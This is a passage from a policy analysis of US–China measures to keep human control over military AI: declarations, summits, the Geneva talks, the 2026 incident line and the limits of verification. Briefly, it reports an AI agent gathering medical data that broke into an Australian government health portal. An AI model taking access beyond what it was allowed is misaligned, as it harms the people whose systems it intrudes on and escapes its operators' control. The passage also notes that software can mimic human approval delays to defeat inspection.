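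Good relations cannot fully explain these measures, because the naval reviews continued past 1980 and the launch notices past 2022, despite worse relations. Their survival doesn't prove they had an effect, since a useless measure can last for decades if it takes little effort. The evidence is strongest for the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after which incidents fell. It is fairly good for the Liberty exchange, in which Kosygin got an explanation for aircraft that could have alarmed him. For launch notices, the effect is mostly inferred from how they work. None of these measures is known to have led either superpower to drop the option of launching on warning.

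The measures that lasted protected both sides from the same accidents. American and Soviet captains ran the same risk of losing a ship in a collision, and neither country wanted the other to mistake its test for an attack. China and the United States do not share risks equally in this way off the Chinese coast. The lasting measures were also run by professionals as routine work. Officers who meet every year regardless of the news do not need their leaders' permission to talk, whereas a call between defense ministers is conspicuous enough that a government can refuse it as a protest.

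Each side's ability to check what the other told it also mattered. In 1967 Kosygin believed Johnson about the carriers because Soviet ships were watching them, and a radar crew can see whether a missile comes from the place given in the launch notice. Nobody could check the 1994 retargeting of missiles. Some measures succeeded despite poor checking, as with the tactical weapons in 1991, because a state lost little if the other side cheated. Bush gave up weapons he no longer needed, which is also why the measure that gave leaders the most time came when they were least afraid of an attack.

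## Measures adopted and proposed for military AI

The Cold War measures that lasted dealt mostly with things a rival could see, such as a missile launch or a ship's position. Since 2023 governments have sought similar measures for military AI, where a rival can see much less. They have produced declarations, summit texts, a statement on nuclear weapons and a promised warning line, but have not agreed on how to verify compliance.

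In the threshold game, a measure can help keep people in control by lowering a state's estimate of the chance that its rival delegates (p), lowering the loss it expects from being slower (L), or raising the harm it expects from accidents (c). Most of the measures below have little effect on any of the three, and a few might make delegation more likely.

### A declaration that the main rivals did not join

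The US State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing it creates no legal duty. Horowitz counts 60 endorsers. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS, a Washington research institute, count 54 countries besides the United States. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

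Endorsing governments accept ten measures. They agree to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train users to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their working lives, and keep safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is part of such a chain even if nobody approves the weapon's individual attacks.

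The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that clause in November, although the Pentagon had already made the same commitment for American forces in 2022.

The declaration probably does very little to p. It does not reassure an American planner who fears that China will delegate, because China has not endorsed it, and it does little to reassure a Chinese planner with the same fear about the United States, because it allows delegation. Its effect on c may be larger, since an army that tests its systems carefully learns how they fail. But endorsers do not have to report their test results, and Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for such tests. Stokes and Remler still consider the principles useful, and suggested that Trump and Xi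 update them and have their militaries work out the details.

### The summits and the Geneva talks

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not.

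The United States and China both declined to sign a nonbinding commitment on military AI at a meeting in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The commitment covered human oversight, risk assessments, robust testing, and openness about how armies use AI to make decisions in conflict. Fewer than half of the countries present signed it, according to *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), an article in The Conversation by the academic Mark Tsagas. Tsagas has little doubt that the American and Chinese refusals made other governments hesitate.

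Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because a scrupulous army might restrict itself while a less conscientious enemy did not. If he meant this literally, the summits cannot succeed by reassuring states about their rivals, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a believable promise from the rival would not change a state's choice. If the situation is closer to a stag hunt, a promise that both sides believed would be enough. The refusals in La Coruña are consistent with either reading, and also with a change of government. The United States signed at the two earlier summits, under Biden, and declined a month after Hegseth published his strategy.

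In late 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted overwhelmingly for two resolutions calling for more scrutiny of the risks of military AI. The United States and Russia voted against them. On June 30, 2026, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a global convention was unrealistic for now. He thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war cover AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command, according to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026).

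On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Because the parties decide by consensus, either country could block the result in 2028.

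The drafters will first have to define what they are regulating. Tsagas writes that governments avoid a common definition for fear that it would restrict their forces on the battlefield. A definition as narrow as the one China offered in 2018 would cover almost no real weapon, and a broad one could include the Phalanx gun. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes separating older autonomous weapons from those that run modern AI models. These models may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and their internal workings can make it hard to determine who was responsible. The separation would let navies keep their missile-defense guns while negotiators argued about the systems whose accidents are hardest to predict.

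### What Biden and Xi agreed

After Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, the White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese version is almost the same. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reports that both leaders also said they would develop military uses of AI in a prudent and responsible way. Stokes and Remler describe a year of "grinding diplomacy" behind the agreement.

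The two leaders' statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the software that detects a launch or recommends a response, or how much time a leader has to decide. A president who approved a launch three minutes after reading a machine's assessment would have complied. The statement also has no procedure for checking compliance.

The agreement lowers a value of p that was already small, since neither country seemed likely to let a machine make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. That may be why they could agree, much as Bush in 1991 gave up weapons he no longer needed. Horowitz would like more countries to promise human control of every nuclear launch, which would rule out an automatic "dead hand" of the kind Soviet engineers studied. As his hypothesis about retaliation implies, he expects the least secure nuclear states, where the promise would matter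 most, to be the least willing to make it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The Lima statement produced no follow-up for eighteen months. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks had followed by early May 2026, according to Stokes and Remler. Later in May, the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, 2026).

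China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents" and to hold another session in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

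Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed there that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

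Bessent's broad wording would cover all three stages that Horowitz and Kahn distinguish, from the decision to begin an operation to the use of each weapon, and might even forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile. His narrow wording covers only the decision to begin, so a general could order an attack and let machines pick every target. "Involved" could also mean approving, watching, or having switched the system on. These wordings are Bessent's paraphrase, not a joint text, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

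The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in 2026, and their presidents apparently discussed its military use, but there is no public sign that their armed forces have negotiated about it. The Chinese defense ministry's summary of the military crisis-communication meeting of November 2 and 3 does not mention AI (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026)). It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue met separately from the summit. Stokes and Remler had asked for working-level talks, first on nuclear operations and then on conventional weapons, among experts who could say what "involved" means for a particular missile battery.

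### The incident line

Bessent said in New York on November 10 that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models and would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in the autumn that he understood the line for these alerts was already running. Officials have not said publicly how serious an incident must be, who would staff the line, or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have standard forms and a staff on duty at all hours.

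The line seems meant for runaway or misused models more than for weapons. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was gathering medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. CCTV reports that the company noticed only in August and told the Australians on September 10. A line can deliver a message in seconds, but it could not have helped during the two months before the company noticed the breach.

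A state is unlikely to use the line for the military accidents that matter most. CCTV also retold a CNN report that American forces on patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it carried nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. A government would have little reason to tell a rival about a blunder that it caught in time. Yet accounts of near misses might persuade officials on both sides that c is higher than they think.

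If two autonomous forces started firing at each other, the first exchange of fire would be over before anyone used the hotline. The hotline could still help afterward by letting one government tell the other that the shooting was a malfunction and that it had ordered its machines to stop. The hotline messages about the USS Liberty in 1967 worked in much the same way. Soviet ships could watch what the American aircraft did next, and a rival could likewise check whether the machines had stopped.

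### Proposals that go further

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre, sets out many of the ideas now in circulation. The best developed is an autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about autonomous vehicles they had deployed and notify each other of accidents. Horowitz thinks this would help because it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident. A government that has reported its minor failures for years is easier to believe when it reports a serious one. As examples of accidents, Stokes and Remler mention a collision between two countries' drone ships and a cyberattack by an AI system on the wrong target.

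An agreement for machines would have to be more exact than the 1972 one, which left captains to judge a safe distance. Programmers would need a specific distance, and a rival who learned it could exploit it, for example by sending boats just inside the limit to force a drone ship out of a strait. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. The United States and China could already discuss one at their yearly review of the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. In Shanghai in November, officers from both countries also settled the topics for their 2027 working group (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)), but the two navies have not said whether these include uncrewed ships.

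*Notice of tests* would extend the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on notice of missile launches to large trials of swarms or drone ships, with states announcing the date and area in advance. This would take little effort and would stop a rival from mistaking a trial for an attack, but it would not reveal who approves firing.

*Marking* would mean lights, paint or a radio signal showing that a vehicle is running autonomously, so that a captain nearby knows not to expect human reactions. But a crew could leave the mark on when a person takes over, or switch it off when the vehicle returns to autonomous control. In wartime, the enemy could also use the mark to identify which vehicles to try to confuse.

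*Exclusion zones* would keep autonomous vehicles out of agreed areas or a set distance apart. Of the proposals, this one bears most directly on L, because distance gives people time. Two swarms flying toward each other at 50 meters a second each would meet in 20 seconds if they started 2 kilometers apart. If they started 60 kilometers apart, they would meet in ten minutes, which is long enough for an officer to ask what is happening. Since a rival cannot see whether a drone is autonomous, the rule would have to cover every uncrewed vehicle in the area, so states would have to give up more to adopt it. China is unlikely to accept such a zone in the Taiwan Strait because it would rather American forces left altogether.

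*Shared testing standards* could raise or lower the threshold for delegating. If common tests expose faults that officials had ignored, perceived c rises and so does the threshold. But if the two sides help each other fix the faults, c falls. With the earlier numbers, a drop in c from 4 to 3 halves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125, so a state would delegate on a weaker suspicion of its rival. The weapons would be safer but more numerous. Fixing the faults may still be worthwhile when armies are going to field the weapons anyway, but it would not preserve human control.

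Geiss suggested a more drastic measure, a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He said he would like the United States and China to take it up. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said the two countries should lead in making rules and not wait for Europe. Thresholds must be measurable, though, and Kritski and Almeida (2026) point out in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change very fast.

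Unofficial groups have also been working on these issues, more slowly. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. The two teams found that each needed to write a glossary so that the other could be sure what its terms meant (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024)). Bessent's uses of "involved" suggest that officials would benefit from glossaries too. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

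| Measure | Quantity it would change | Likely effect | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, REAIM texts | p | Very small | Nothing |
| Biden–Xi statement | p, for nuclear launch | Lowers an already small chance | Nothing |
| Incident line | Harm from machines escalating against each other | Lowers it after the first exchange | Whether a reported stop is real |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Harm from accidents | Lowers it | Conduct at close range |
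| Notice of tests | None of the three | Fewer false alarms | Whether trials match notices |
| Marking | p | Small | The mark, not the mode |
| Exclusion zones | L | Lowers it | Where uncrewed vehicles are |
| Shared testing standards | c | Up or down | Methods, but probably not results |

### What an inspector cannot see

Officers approve strikes on a screen in a headquarters or a control van, so even watching a drone's whole flight would not show whether an officer had approved its strike. Horowitz accepts that some uncertainty about a system's autonomy will always remain because autonomy "is not directly observable".

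Even if a government let inspectors in, they would have to read the weapon's software, which the government would resist because the code would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. They would also have to confirm that every weapon of that type ran the same version. They still would not know how crews used the weapons, because systems such as Aegis and Patriot can run in a more or less automatic mode on the same software.

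Inspection by sampling works well for things that are slow to change. If 10 percent of a state's missiles carried a forbidden part, inspectors who checked 20 at random would find at least one about 88 percent of the time. If the state were instead using a forbidden setting and had a few hours' warning, it could change the setting back on every weapon, and the chance of detection would drop to roughly zero.

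Software updates also make inspection harder. An inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if any part of the program does, and check on the next visit that it still matches. But armies at war often change their drones' software, and any update, harmless or forbidden, changes the fingerprint. Inspectors would have to examine each new version or trust the state to certify its own.

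In a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy. For each attack, the military would save a record showing what the operator saw and that the operator gave the order. It would keep the record secret and deposit only a digital fingerprint of it with an international body. If another state later questioned the attack, the body could request the record and check it against the fingerprint, which would reveal whether the record had been changed.

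Depositing approval records does not stop a government from faking them beforehand or leaving an attack out. The records also show that somebody approved an attack, but not how carefully they reviewed it. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name, as one described doing in Gaza, would leave the same record as one who checked it thoroughly. The target selection logs that the Senate committee wants for American weapons would show the difference if they recorded review times, but the committee wants them for American investigators, not Chinese ones.

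Outsiders can also infer something about human control from a weapon's behavior. A weapon that responds to a threat in a tenth of a second did not wait for a person's approval. A slower response does not prove that a person approved it, because software can be programmed to imitate a human delay of ten seconds. A drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts its radio link must be able to finish without an operator. A fiber-optic drone keeps its link despite jamming, but observers cannot tell from the cable whether a person is controlling it.

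Negotiators can avoid some verification problems by regulating what is visible. For example, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft and submarines would be easier to check than a rule about who gives the launch order. However, it would mean asking Russia to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-capable underwater drone.

### The case against, and the replies

Critics say these measures would slow the more scrupulous side and hide cheating by the other. Stokes and Remler take the objection seriously, citing China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. They reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can confidently promote responsible behavior without giving up capabilities. This is a fair answer to the fear of being held back, but a weaker one to the fear of cheating, because a measure that requires nothing new of the United States probably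 requires little of China either.

In the game with the earlier numbers (g = 2, c = 4 and L = 10), suppose the true chance that the rival delegates is 0.6. A state that believes the rival's promise and keeps human control has an expected payoff of −6, compared with −3.2 if it delegates, so misplaced trust leaves it 2.8 worse off. If the true chance is 0.1, a state that delegates out of needless fear gets −2.2 instead of −1, which leaves it 1.2 worse off. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds fairly generally. An unverifiable promise is safest where being slower does little harm. This favors promises about nuclear launch by states with secure submarines and counts against unchecked promises about air defense.

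A related worry is that diplomacy leads to accommodation. Stokes and Remler answer that talks are also a way to deliver firm messages and to tell a rival how the United States would respond to particular acts. In September, after agreeing to the incident line, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent insisted in November that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition", but said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

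Openness also has risks. Horowitz warns that disclosure could reveal a state's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. He thinks the easiest measures would resemble the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which improve safety without adding power, but he admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be. Former American officials have defended the talks with China by arguing that they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read this argument too, which gives them a reason to say less. The racing models suggest that if the talks revealed how close the two sides were, both might cut their testing.
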